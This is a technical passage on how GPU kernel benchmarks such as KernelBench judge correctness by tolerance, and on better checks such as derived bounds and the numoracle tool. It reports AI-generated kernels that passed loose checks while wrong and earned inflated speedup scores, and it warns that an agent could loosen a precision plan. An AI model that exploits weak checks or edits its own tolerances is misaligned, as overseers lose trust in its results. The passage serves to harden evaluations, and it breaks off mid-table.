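They also found three less obvious faulty kernels that pass. One lacks a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait until the others have written their partial results, so some threads may read those results before they are written. Another skips half of the output positions. The third stores every value one position to the right of where it belongs. On a smaller matrix, the second and third kernels had errors of up to 7.7 × 10^-4 and 6.5 × 10^-4. Both exceed the fp32 tolerance, so the same check would have caught them if the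 rows had been shorter.

Du and colleagues measured how the problem grows with row length, using KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2. For a softmax over 64 entries, the check misses relative errors of up to 39%. For 393,216 entries, it misses errors of up to 2,500 times the correct value. Log-softmax, the logarithm of the same outputs, is much easier to check because its values are near −13 for rows of this length, so a kernel that returned zeros would fail.

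Other tasks have the same problem as softmax. Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 level-1 tasks and found four where a tensor of zeros passes at the bf16 tolerance. In two of those four, it also passes at the fp32 tolerance.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 10^-4 (fp32) | Zeros pass at 10^-2 (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.0 × 10^-6 | yes | yes |
| Division by the Frobenius norm | 4.0 × 10^-5 | yes | yes |
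| Minimum along one dimension | 3.6 × 10^-3 | no | yes |
| Division by the L2 norm | 6.8 × 10^-3 | no | yes |

Two generated kernels in their own results had benefited from this. One was the softmax whose rows summed to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were 384 times too large but still only around 10^-3, so the error fell within the bf16 tolerance. The harness scored it at 1.741 times PyTorch's speed, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it only because that speedup is physically impossible for softmax, whose speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can move data to and from memory.

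KernelBench's static check for cheating searches the code for calls to library functions. Neither kernel called any, so neither triggered it. The model had not been trained against the check, and both kernels came from ordinary sampling. This suggests that a loose tolerance accepts wrong kernels even without a search for them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, filtered out or modified weak tasks for its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, METR's filters removed 43 tasks, including some whose outputs were too small to check with a tolerance of 10^-2. The lab's revision repaired many of these tasks, but it also enlarged tensors to make each task run for 1 to 15 milliseconds, and longer rows make softmax outputs smaller. Martínez and Sorensen found their faulty kernels in the revised version.

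Agarwal and colleagues made the same mistake themselves when they wrote 12 new tasks for recommender systems. In the first draft, one task's largest output was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 10^-2. After they changed the initial values, every task's largest output was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. This prevents a kernel that returns only zeros from passing, but the check can still miss large errors in a tensor's small entries.

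### Correct kernels that fail

Another level-1 task multiplies a matrix by a vector. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right in fp32. The harness rejected it with a maximum difference of 53.5.

Each output in this task is a sum of 1,048,576 products of two numbers between 0 and 1. The products average 1/4, so the outputs are around 262,000. (Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", which cannot be right for these inputs.) The allowance is therefore about 26. The difference of 53.5 is twice the allowance but only 0.02% of the output.

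The difference comes from the order of addition. Once the running sum passes 131,072, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 1/64 apart. Each further addition can be off by up to 1/128, and adding a product smaller than 1/128 does not change the sum. This continues for about half a million additions per output. A kernel that first adds the products in blocks has less rounding error because most of its partial sums stay small, where fp32 numbers are closer together. PyTorch does not specify the order it uses.

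Martínez and Sorensen then switched the kernel to Kahan summation, which stores the rounding error from each addition in a second variable and corrects for it in the next addition. The maximum difference fell to about 0.03, the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 262,144.

They say it is not clear in advance whether the textbook kernel or PyTorch is closer to the true result. But Kahan summation is normally accurate to about the last digit for a sum of positive numbers, so PyTorch's result was probably almost exact and the textbook kernel off by about 53. The rejection is therefore false only if the contract permits a plain running sum in fp32, and KernelBench's contract does not specify whether it does. Martínez and Sorensen could not reproduce the failure on a similar task with shorter sums, so the same method of addition passes one task and fails another.

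Their other example involves TF32, which has a ten-bit fraction. Five generated Triton kernels for matrix products failed at a tolerance of 10^-4 and passed at 10^-3. The smallest tolerances they passed were between 7.3 × 10^-4 and 9.2 × 10^-4. This is about what one would expect, because rounding to ten bits can change each input by up to 2^-11, or 0.05%, and so change a product by almost 0.1%.

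None of the five kernels enabled TF32 explicitly. Triton's matrix-product instruction uses it by default for fp32 inputs on recent NVIDIA GPUs, whereas PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix products. When Martínez and Sorensen set the Triton option for full fp32 multiplication, all five kernels passed with no other change, but they ran considerably slower. An agent whose kernels must pass at a tolerance of 10^-4 therefore has to give up speed that its user might have preferred to keep.

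### Rounding error depends on the terms

The false acceptances and the false rejections have a common cause. When a kernel adds n terms t₁, …, tₙ, its rounding error is at most about

n · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|),

where u is the unit roundoff of the format in which it adds. The check, however, allows

atol + rtol · |t₁ + … + tₙ|.

A correct kernel's rounding error depends on how many terms there are, how large they are, and the number format. The tolerance depends only on the size of the result and a fixed constant, so it can be much larger than the rounding error and accept a wrong kernel, or much smaller and reject a right one.

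A kernel that adds 1,000,000, 0.04 and −1,000,000 in that order in fp32 gets 0.0625, because fp32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. A kernel that adds the two large numbers first gets 0.04. Both kernels round each addition correctly, but their results differ by 0.0225, and the allowance at 10^-4 is only about 0.0001. If the last number is +1,000,000 instead, the check is far too loose, because the result is about two million and the allowance is 200, while the error is at most about 0.1.

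Du and colleagues observed the same effect in a sum of 4,096 terms. Mixed-sign inputs scaled up by 300 made a correct fp32 kernel fail at a tolerance of 10^-2. The kernel passed with much larger inputs of a single sign, because the result and the allowed error grew along with the actual error.

For the softmax task, the tolerance of 10^-4 is too loose. By the error bound from Blanchard and colleagues, an fp32 softmax over 393,216 entries has a relative error of at most about 2.3%. For the largest output, this is an absolute error of about 10^-7, a thousandth of the tolerance. The textbook matrix-vector kernel needed twice the tolerance. A single tolerance for both tasks would either reject that kernel or leave softmax almost unchecked.

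Rounding error depends on the input as well as the operation, so choosing a tolerance for each operation does not solve the problem. RMSNorm adds a small constant ε to each row's mean square to prevent division by zero. If a row's mean square is close to ε, the division magnifies every rounding error. Shi emulated correct versions of the bf16 RMSNorm gradient kernel with different orders of addition, then looked for the smallest tolerance (with atol equal to rtol) that passed all of them. Against a PyTorch reference, normally distributed inputs needed 0.00625, and rows with a mean square close to ε needed 0.125. A tolerance tuned on ordinary inputs will therefore reject correct kernels on rows like these, but raising it to 0.125 will permit errors on ordinary inputs 20 times larger than necessary. Against a float64 reference, a different type of input needed the largest tolerance, so the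 tolerance depends on the reference too.

Shi also ran correct kernels from three libraries on unusual inputs, with 3,600 runs for each type of input. A tolerance of 10^-2 rejected 22.2% of runs when the inputs' magnitudes ranged from a thousandth to a thousand, and also 22.2% when the rows had a large common offset, which normalisation has to subtract. It rejected only 1.4% when the inputs were close to the smallest numbers the format can hold, but at that size the absolute tolerance exceeds the outputs, so even a kernel that returns nonsense can pass.

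For a few tasks, no tolerance of the usual size works. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench networks whose fp32 references differ from their float64 versions by more than the 10^-2 tolerance allows. In one, the reference is off by up to 0.74.

### How tolerances drift

A test that rejects a correct kernel interrupts someone's work, but one that passes a wrong kernel causes no trouble until someone finds the fault another way. This is likely to push tolerances up, and the history of kernel libraries suggests that it does.

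Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them, based on the histories of 11 libraries up to October 2026, including vLLM, FlashAttention and Liger. A program flagged 125 changes that appeared to loosen a test and 70 that appeared to tighten one. Of the 40 changes checked in each group, 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings were genuine. Applying those rates to the totals gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings.

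Some current tolerances are hard to defend. AMD's aiter library had an absolute tolerance of 100 in its tests for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of a network's parts. A proposal in the project would replace this with a value calculated from the number formats and the length of the sums. Liger's bf16 test for SwiGLU, a common activation block, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass if every correct value were below 10,000 in magnitude.

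A bug in vLLM, a library for running language models, shows what a loose test can miss. The bug was in the kernels for Mamba2, an architecture that processes a sequence in chunks and carries a running state along it. To use the GPU fully, vLLM packs several sequences one after another, so a new sequence can begin in the middle of a chunk. If that sequence already had a state from earlier processing, and the chunk was longer than one tile, the kernel read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted the output.

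The test set both tolerances to 0.5 for most chunk sizes, so if the correct value was 1, it accepted anything from 0 to 2. The test also compared only one attention-style head and one channel of the output, and it had no bf16 case for packed sequences. When the maintainers fixed the bug in August 2025, they tightened the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on sequence length.

The old test's narrow coverage probably helped the bug survive at least as much as its tolerances did. When Shi reproduced the bug, the errors exceeded the old test's tolerances in 75 of 80 runs, so even a loose test could catch them with suitable inputs.

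The repair left a related fault that affected sequences that began in one chunk and continued into the next, and the maintainers fixed it in a later release. Shi found that a tolerance of 10^-2 detected this fault in 51 cases but also rejected 35 runs of the corrected kernel.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

Agarwal and colleagues propose measures of error that stay the same if every output is multiplied by the same number. Let y be the reference's output and ŷ the candidate's. The relative Frobenius error is

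‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. They accept a bf16 kernel only if this is below 2%. They also divide the largest single error by the largest output,

max|ŷ − y| / max|y|,

and require this to be below 5%. Finally, they compare the share of the output that the candidate has filled with non-zero values with the same share in the reference. The comparison with the reference is necessary because some correct outputs are mostly or partly zero. In the product of two upper-triangular matrices, for example, a correct kernel needs to write only 50.01% of the entries.

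These measures would have rejected a softmax of zeros, since its relative error is 100% at any row length. They also reduce false rejections, since the textbook matrix-vector kernel was off by 0.02% and the TF32 products by less than 0.1%, both well within the limits.

Other faults still pass. The table gives the results for four wrong outputs, calculated from the definitions.

| Wrong output | Relative Frobenius error (limit 2%) | Largest error / largest output (limit 5%) | Share written |
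|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax task, all zeros | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax task, last 150 entries of each row missing | 1.95% | about 100% | 99.96% |
| One row of 100s and three rows of 1s, with 2 in place of every 1 | 1.7% | 1% | 100% |
| Every entry 1% too large | 1% | 1% | 100% |

The relative Frobenius error is an average over the whole tensor, so it can miss a fault confined to a few entries. A kernel that mishandles the end of every softmax row can leave about 150 of the 393,216 entries empty and still have an error below 2%. The largest-error measure catches this fault easily because some of the empty entries should hold some of the largest outputs.

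But both measures are weak when a tensor contains values of very different sizes. In the third example, three quarters of the entries are twice what they should be, yet the kernel passes every check because one row is much larger than the rest. The ordinary rule with both tolerances at 10^-2 would have rejected it, since it compares each entry's error with a separate allowance. A harness that replaces the ordinary rule with the new measures will therefore miss some faults that the rule would catch, and it would do better to require the kernel to pass the old rule as well as the new measures. It could also compute the new measures row by row, which catches this example but can still miss errors in small entries when the same row contains much larger ones.

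The share of the output written detects only missing work. Agarwal and colleagues say that any one of their checks catches both of the faulty softmax kernels they found, but this seems to overstate what the share written can detect. The kernel whose rows summed to 384 filled its whole output with non-zero numbers, so this measure alone should have passed it. The measure can also miss unwritten positions if the candidate's output buffer still contains numbers from an earlier calculation, because those positions count as written.

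The 2% and 5% limits are also fixed numbers chosen for bf16. For large fp32 outputs, 2% is 200 times looser than KernelBench's relative tolerance, and a kernel could do much of its arithmetic in bf16 and stay within that limit. An owner who adopts these measures for fp32 has to choose new limits, again based on the length of the sums and the permitted roundings.

Cancellation remains a problem. When the terms of a sum nearly cancel, the result is small and the error is large relative to it. In the fp32 example, the kernel that returned 0.0625 instead of 0.04 has a relative error of 56%, so both measures would reject it if that sum were the whole output. Dividing by the largest output helps only if some other output is large. If every correct output is zero, the harness needs a minimum denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and that minimum acts as an absolute tolerance. To account for cancellation,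 the harness must compute the allowance from the terms of each sum, because it can't determine how much cancelled from the outputs alone.

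## How can the allowed error be derived instead of picked?

The owner of a contract can derive the tolerance by measuring how far the outputs of correct kernels differ from a float64 reference, or by calculating how much rounding error a correct kernel can produce. Measuring is easier, but it requires a correct kernel, and the result may hold only for inputs like the ones measured.

### Measuring correct kernels

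In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) used 16 correct and 10 faulty kernels, run in two number formats on one GPU model. The faults imitate mistakes that language models make. For each operation and format, Sarkar recorded the largest absolute error in each run of the correct kernel, took the 95th percentile of these errors (the level that 95% of runs stay below) and multiplied it by 1.5. The result replaced the hand-picked atol.

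Seven of the faulty kernels had a correct counterpart to calibrate against. With the hand-picked tolerances, the check rejected 1,805 of their 2,467 runs, or 73.2%. With the calibrated tolerances, it rejected 2,034, or 82.4%. False rejections rose from zero to 20 of 1,882 correct runs.

Some of the hand-picked tolerances were very loose. For attention in fp16, calibration lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. For layer normalisation in fp32, the factor was only 7. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. For one of these in fp16, the share of rejected runs rose from 28% to 66%. The old tolerance already rejected 96% of runs of a faulty kernel for GELU, an activation function, and calibration did not change that share.

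The rate of false rejections is low partly because Sarkar set and tested the tolerances on the same runs, and no more than about 5% of runs can exceed their own 95th percentile. Shi calibrated the method on normally distributed inputs of one shape and tested it on other shapes and distributions. The method rejected 32% of correct runs for kernels from Liger, 31% for those from Unsloth (a library for fine-tuning language models) and 41% for those from vLLM. On rows whose mean square or variance was close to ε, the small constant that normalisation adds, it rejected 90% to 100%. When Shi calibrated on the test inputs instead, the rates for the three libraries fell to between 2% and 5%, but nearly all the rows close to ε still failed.

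A more basic objection, from Shah and Shrestha, is that the method needs a collection of correct runs before it can test a kernel. A library with a mature kernel has these runs and can use them to test the next version. A newly invented operation has none, because the agent is supposed to produce its first correct kernel.

### Formulas from the format and the length of the sum

A formula needs no earlier kernel. AMD's *check_err.hpp Source File*, from the company's Composable Kernel library, calculates the relative tolerance from three number formats and the number of additions, K:

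rtol = max(u of the computing format, u of the output format, K · u of the accumulating format).

Here u is the unit roundoff, and the accumulating format is the format the kernel uses for its running sum. For the absolute tolerance, the code multiplies the same quantity by the largest possible output value. Integer outputs must match exactly.

The rule proposed for AMD's aiter library is very similar. According to Shi, it rounds the largest reference output down to a power of two, doubles the output format's term in the absolute tolerance, and multiplies both tolerances by a safety factor.

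For a matrix product with K = 4,096 that adds in fp32 and stores its result in bf16, K times the fp32 roundoff is 0.00024. This is well below the bf16 roundoff of 0.0039, so the final store determines the tolerance. If the largest output is 100 and the safety factor is 1, the proposal gives rtol = 0.0039 and atol = 0.5. That atol is sensible for outputs near 100, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart. But it applies to every entry, so a kernel that returns 0 where the answer is 0.3 will pass. The formula can also be too strict when large terms cancel in every output, because it depends on the largest output and not on the terms of each sum.

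Shah and Shrestha use a different formula for sums of N terms:

atol = 4 · ε · √N · scale.

Here ε is the precision of the number format, not the constant used in normalisation, and scale is the size of the values. With ε = 2^-23, the gap between 1 and the next fp32 number, and N = 4,096, the formula gives 3.1 × 10^-5 times the scale, which matches the threshold they report. To test the threshold, they added errors of known size to the output of a correct operation. The correct kernel's own error was 2.9 × 10^-7, about 110 times below the threshold, and the smallest error from a wrong kernel was 2.4 × 10^-3, about 76 times above it. The gap is so wide that the exact factor in the formula hardly matters for the faults they considered, but smaller errors can still pass.

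They argue that a derived threshold, unlike a fitted one, works for operations that are new to the harness. However, they calibrated their own formula on six kernels they had written, so it is partly empirical. The formula also depends heavily on the choice of scale. The allowed error accounts for cancellation only if the scale comes from the terms of each sum rather than from the result.

### From n to √n

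The allowed error grows in proportion to the length of the sum in AMD's formulas, but with the square root of the length in Shah and Shrestha's formula, because they make different assumptions about how rounding errors combine.

The bound given earlier for a sum of n terms, about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, covers the worst case. (The exact factor is nu/(1 − nu), which is nearly the same when nu is small.) Mary, in *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, explains why real errors rarely come near this bound. To reach it, every rounding would have to err by the maximum amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and their total grows like √n.

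Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned it into a theorem that holds for any n. The argument for a sum of products has four steps:

1. Each term passes through at most n roundings on its way into the result. Each rounding multiplies it by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u.
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of these n factors is a sum of n small, independent random numbers.
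3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to stray from its average. It follows that the product of the factors differs from 1 by at most about λ√n · u, except with a probability of about 2·exp(−λ²/2).
4. There are n terms, so the chance that any of them exceeds this limit is at most about 2n·exp(−λ²/2).

Except with that probability, the error of the whole sum is therefore at most about

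λ · √n · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|).

The owner chooses an acceptable failure probability and solves for λ. For n = 4,096 and a probability of 10^-6, λ = √(2 ln(2 × 4,096 / 10^-6)), or about 6.8. The table compares the two bounds in fp32 for this length and for the matrix-vector task from the previous section. Both bounds are multiples of the sum of absolute terms.

| | n = 4,096 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
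| Worst-case bound, n · u | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 6.3 × 10^-2 |
| λ for a failure probability of 10^-6 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Probabilistic bound, λ · √n · u | 2.6 × 10^-5 | 4.6 × 10^-4 |

For 4,096 terms, the probabilistic bound is about nine times smaller than the worst-case bound. For fewer than about 36 terms, the worst-case bound is smaller, so a harness should calculate both and use the smaller one.

The textbook kernel that KernelBench rejected in the matrix-vector task was off by up to 53.5 on values around 262,000. All the terms are positive, so the sum of their absolute values equals the result. The probabilistic bound allows an error of about 120, and the worst-case bound allows about 16,000. Either bound would accept the kernel, but the worst-case bound would also accept an error of 6%.

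Even the probabilistic bound is usually looser than necessary. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 fp32 inner products (sums of products of paired entries) of random numbers between 0 and 1. The theory requires λ to be about 6 or more, but the bound with λ = 1 held in all but one run, and that run needed only λ = 1.02. For matrix factorisations and linear systems from real applications, λ = 2.26 was always enough. A faulty kernel can therefore make several times the normal rounding error and stay within the bound.

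#### When the errors do not cancel

Higham and Mary found two cases in which the probabilistic bound fails. One is a very long sum of non-negative numbers, added one at a time. As in the matrix-vector task, small terms eventually stop changing the total, so the errors are mostly in one direction. In a test with 100 million terms, the error began to grow much faster after about a million additions and exceeded the bound. Increasing λ does not fix the bound, because by that point the error grows faster than √n. The matrix-vector task has just over a million terms, close to where the faster growth began in that test. Its textbook kernel needs a λ of about 3.3, much more than shorter sums need. In fp16, the faster growth begins at around 10,000 terms.

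The other case is a sum of identical terms. Between one power of two and the next, fp32 numbers are evenly spaced, so adding the same number repeatedly causes the same rounding error each time. A test tensor filled with a single value can produce this effect, and the error then grows faster than √n.

Hardware can also break the assumption. The matrix units of some GPUs cut off the extra bits of a running sum instead of rounding to the nearest number, which always moves the result towards zero. According to PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought*, the output of the FP8 matrix unit may look like fp32 although the unit never calculated the lowest bits. Using the fp32 roundoff in a formula for such a unit gives a bound that is too small. The article describes measuring the true precision by setting more and more of the output's lowest bits to zero until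 the result changes.

### Following the error through a whole kernel

These bounds cover a single sum or product, but most kernels chain several operations. An early rounding error can grow or shrink in later steps. Shi built numoracle, which tracks the error through a whole reference program and calculates a separate allowed error for each output element.

The owner writes the reference much like ordinary PyTorch code but names the format in which each operation rounds. These annotations are the precision plan. For Liger's RMSNorm in bf16, the reference squares the entries of a row, adds them in fp32 and divides by the row length. It then adds ε, takes the reciprocal square root and multiplies each entry by the result, all in fp32. Finally, it rounds each product to bf16, multiplies it by a weight in fp32 and stores the output in bf16.

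numoracle runs this program in float64 on the candidate's inputs. For each value it keeps a record of how much error a correct kernel could have built up by that point. The record has a fixed part, for errors that may all go in the same direction, and a random part, for errors that should partly cancel. It changes as the program runs:

- An input has no error, because the candidate and the reference receive the same numbers.
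- A rounding adds a random error of at most about u times the value.
- A sum of n terms adds a random error of about √n · u times the sum of absolute terms, whatever the order of addition.
- A function such as the reciprocal square root multiplies the existing error by the function's slope. It also adds a fixed error, because GPUs compute such functions only approximately.
- If one rounded value enters several terms of a sum, its error has the same sign in each, so numoracle adds these errors at full size.

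Shi illustrates the last rule with a sum of 4,096 ones, each multiplied by 1 + 3/512. Rounding 1 + 3/512 to bf16 changes it by 1/512, and the same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating these errors as independent would set the allowed error at only 1.42 and reject every correct kernel, whereas numoracle allows 17.1.

At the end, the allowed error for each output element is

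B = D + min(W, λR).

D is the fixed part. W is the largest possible sum of the random errors if they all had the same sign. R is the square root of the sum of the squares of their maximum sizes, which treats the errors as independent, except that errors with a common origin are added directly. The factor λ is √(2 ln(8N/δ)), where N is the number of output elements in the call and δ is the accepted probability of a false rejection. Shi set δ to 10^-6 per call, which makes λ about 7.7 for a million outputs. The allowance is larger for inputs that magnify rounding errors and smaller for others, so the owner doesn't have to choose one tolerance for both.

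#### The interval of acceptable stored values

A second check uses the fact that a 16-bit output can take only certain values. Suppose the exact result is 100.38 and a correct kernel's value just before the final store is off by at most 0.01. Every number from 100.37 to 100.39 rounds to 100.5 in bf16, so 100.5 is the only acceptable output. If the exact result were 100.249, the range would include 100.25, the midpoint between 100 and 100.5, so either output would be acceptable.

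The first check alone is weaker than the interval check. For the exact result of 100.38, it also has to allow for the final rounding, which brings the allowed error to about 0.40. A kernel that cuts off the extra bits instead of rounding returns 100, and its error of 0.38 passes the first check but fails the interval check.

Cutting off bits instead of rounding gives the right answer about half the time, so a single element may not reveal the fault. Shi proves that the interval check catches it with a probability of at least about 1/4 per element, if the error before the store is at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring representable numbers and the exact values are spread evenly within the gaps. With 50 independent elements, the probability that the check misses the fault is at most about two in a million.

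### What numoracle assumes

The most questionable assumption is that each rounding error averages zero regardless of the earlier errors. Shi considers this plausible when the test inputs vary in their lowest bits, but false for structured inputs such as tensors of identical values. The failure probability of 10^-6 applies to the modelled errors, not to repeated runs. A deterministic kernel makes the same errors on the same input every time, so a correct kernel that fails by chance will fail again on a rerun.

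Owners who do not want to rely on this assumption can use numoracle's fixed-input mode, which replaces λR with the worst-case total W throughout. In Shi's main tests, this mode detected as many faulty kernels as the normal mode, though on somewhat fewer inputs. The bounds widen little for these kernels because the final rounding to 16 bits dominates their error, so fixed-input mode seems the better choice for normalisation and activation kernels with 16-bit outputs. For matrix products in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, however, the bounds became two to three times wider. For cross-entropy, a common training loss, they became more than four times wider, and the mode missed a real bug on all 20 inputs in an fp16 group where the normal mode had detected it every time.

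numoracle also relies on the GPU's mathematical functions being as accurate as it assumes. A calibration step of less than a minute compares each function with float64 on about four million inputs. It also measures how the matrix units add. On both GPUs in the study, their sums were biased towards zero, so numoracle adds this error to the fixed part. For 4,096 products on the newer GPU, this comes to about 5.5 × 10^-4 times the sum of absolute terms, 21 times the probabilistic bound for ordinary rounding.

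Calibration can miss rare inputs. A stress test with one large product and many tiny ones produced errors up to 1.97 times what an earlier version of numoracle allowed, so Shi enlarged the allowance. Reviews also found several mistakes in the rules for tracking errors. Shi fixed them and reran the affected tests, but a tool this complicated is much more likely to contain bugs than a single inequality.

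The precision plan must also be correct. Each extra rounding in it increases the allowed error, so the plan needs the same protection from the agent as a numerical tolerance.

### Testing it on real kernels

Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from Liger, Unsloth and vLLM. Each ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32, with four shapes, on an RTX PRO 6000 and an older A100. The inputs included normal distributions, distributions with more extreme values, and rows with a few very large channels.

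To measure how well the rules detect faults, Shi made mutants, copies of correct kernels with one deliberate fault each. Removing those that crashed or never changed the output left 124. Some shift the boundary at the end of a row by one position or put ε in the wrong place. Others add an extra rounding, keep a sum or a constant in too low a precision, or cut off bits when storing. A rule detects a mutant if, on the same input, it rejects the mutant and accepts the original kernel.

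To measure false rejections, on each GPU Shi ran the original kernels 3,960 times and harmless variants of them 30,000 times. The variants had changes such as different block sizes or orders of addition. numoracle rejected none of these 33,960 runs on either GPU. The table compares numoracle with four fixed rules on the RTX PRO 6000.

| Rule | Mutants detected, of 124 | Correct Liger runs rejected | Correct Unsloth runs rejected | Correct vLLM runs rejected |
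|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| aiter formula, safety factor 1 | 83 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Each library's own tolerances | 77 | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% |
| Both tolerances at 10^-2 | 76 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| Defaults of PyTorch's test function | 59 | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% |

The libraries' own tests cover fewer formats than the other rules. On the inputs they do cover, numoracle detected 106 mutants to their 77.

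Two features of the experiment favour numoracle. First, numoracle's reference is a float64 calculation, while the fixed rules compare the kernel with PyTorch's output in the kernel's own format, as the libraries' tests do. Some of the fixed rules' false rejections therefore come from an inaccurate reference rather than the tolerance. Second, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected every correct vLLM run, so by the definition of detection they could not detect any vLLM mutants.

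The choice of mutants also matters. About two thirds of them change only the kernel's rounding or precision, the kind of fault numoracle is designed to find. The difference might be smaller for kernels that skip work or read the wrong data, because many such faults cause errors large enough for a loose tolerance to catch.

#### Tuned tolerances

A fairer comparison uses tuned tolerances and a float64 reference for the simple rule. For each operator and format, Shi searched a grid of atol and rtol values and kept the pair that detected the most mutants without rejecting any correct run. On the inputs used for tuning, the simple rule did as well as numoracle. It detected 51 of the 53 Liger mutants with a float64 reference and 52 with a PyTorch reference, while numoracle detected 50.

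But tuning a tolerance this way requires knowing the faults and the test inputs in advance, and the tuned tolerances did not carry over to other inputs. On normalisation rows close to ε, they rejected 52% of correct runs with the float64 reference and 70% with the PyTorch reference. numoracle rejected no correct runs on these rows and detected all 22 mutants that affect them.

Shi then tried 400 configurations that a developer could set up in advance, using ten normally distributed inputs of one shape. The configurations included separate tolerances for each output, both kinds of reference, and safety factors from 1 to 16. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger inputs, the best detected 31 of 53 mutants. With the limit raised to 10%, the best detected 42. Every configuration that matched numoracle's 50 detections rejected at least 12% of correct runs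 on the main inputs and 35% on rows close to ε.

Numoracle's advantage was smaller for the other two libraries. At no more than 1% false rejections, the best configuration detected 22 of 27 Unsloth mutants and 36 of 44 vLLM mutants, while numoracle detected 25 and 41. Neither difference is statistically significant. A tuned tolerance is therefore a reasonable choice for a kernel that will always receive the same kind of input, provided the owner tunes it on realistic data against float64. It is a poor choice if the agent's kernel must also work on unusual inputs.

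#### Bugs that developers had fixed

Shi also replayed nine past changes to the three libraries, running the code from before and after each change on the same inputs. Eight of the changes fixed a loss of accuracy. numoracle detected all eight faults on at least some inputs and never rejected the corrected code. The ninth was the GEGLU change that made Liger's rounding match Hugging Face's. Both versions of that code were accurate.

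One of the eight faults was in a Liger kernel that combines a matrix product with a training loss. The kernel kept an intermediate result in the format of the inputs instead of a more precise one. numoracle detected this on 128 of 200 inputs. A tolerance that Shi had tuned on normal inputs against PyTorch detected it on only one and wrongly rejected the repaired kernel on 101. A tolerance chosen with hindsight against float64 did as well as numoracle, with 129 detections and no false rejections. On the A100, numoracle detected the fault on only 86 inputs, because it allows more error for that GPU's matrix units.

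In vLLM's Mamba2 kernel, numoracle detected the wrong memory offset in all 120 runs. A related fault remained after the first repair, and numoracle detected it in 83 of 90 runs. It accepted every run of the fully corrected kernel, including those that had failed at a tolerance of 10^-2.

#### When numoracle cannot decide

numoracle can also return a third verdict, "inconclusive", when it can't guarantee that a correct kernel's values stay within the range of the number format. Shi ran correct kernels and harmless variants 17,016 times on each GPU with unusual inputs, such as very large or very small numbers. No run failed, but in the final version of numoracle 634 of them, or 3.7%, were inconclusive. All of these were fp16 activation kernels with outputs near the format's upper limit, and part of the cause was an overly cautious estimate of how sharply one of the functions curves.

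The inconclusive verdict depends only on the reference, the precision plan and the input, so an agent cannot cause it by writing a strange kernel. The contract still needs a rule for this verdict, and the simplest is to count it as neither a pass nor a failure and to require enough conclusive tests of each kind.

#### The cost of checking

Checking all outputs of a Liger kernel took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, but the absolute times are short. On the RTX PRO 6000, the kernels took 0.09 to 0.17 milliseconds and the checks took 5 to 14 milliseconds. Running the annotated reference and checking the outputs together took a median of 21 milliseconds, so 20 test inputs take less than half a second. Everything took about three times as long on the A100.

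The larger burden is the owner's time. The annotated references for Liger take 10 to 29 lines each, but the one for Mamba2 takes 145 lines, including helper functions. The owner also has to know where a correct kernel may round. For a new operation, the owner must therefore choose the precision plan before the agent starts, which a sound contract requires anyway.

#### The faults it missed

numoracle missed eight of the 124 mutants, for several different reasons. One Unsloth mutant was closer to the float64 result than the original kernel, so it is hard to call it faulty. Three vLLM mutants had exactly the same largest error as the correct kernel. Another mutant, which adds an extra rounding to Liger's cross-entropy loss, stayed within an allowance that was too generous.

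The allowance is least precise for fp32 kernels, because their rounding errors are so small that the margin for approximate functions such as the exponential makes up most of it. numoracle rejected 85% of Liger mutant runs in bf16 but only 43% in fp32, about the same as PyTorch's defaults. For cross-entropy, a correct kernel's largest error was typically only 5% of the allowance.

The remaining three mutants add ε in the wrong place when normalising a row. If the row's mean square is around 1, this changes the output by about one part in a million, far less than the final rounding to bf16. On the main inputs, the change stayed within numoracle's allowance, though Shi does not rule out that another kind of check could detect it there. On rows with a mean square close to ε, the mistake changes the output by orders of magnitude, and numoracle detected it every time.

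## Which inputs and checks expose a wrong kernel?

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a test reveals a fault only if the fault changes the output on the tested inputs. The misplaced ε showed up only on unusual rows. KernelBench draws all its inputs from [0, 1), which hides other faults. Du and colleagues point out that a kernel missing a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, still returns exactly the right answer because no input is negative. A softmax that does not subtract the row's largest entry also passes, because e^x cannot overflow when x is below 1. More draws from the same range would not catch either fault. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) add in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* that some bugs appear only when several input values have a precise relationship, which random numbers almost never produce.

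### Inputs aimed at particular faults

An *adversarial input* is a test input chosen because wrong kernels are likely to fail on it. The table pairs such inputs with the faults they target. Many of the pairs come from Du and colleagues' published list of mutation rules.

| Input | Fault it exposes | Why ordinary random inputs miss it |
|---|---|---|
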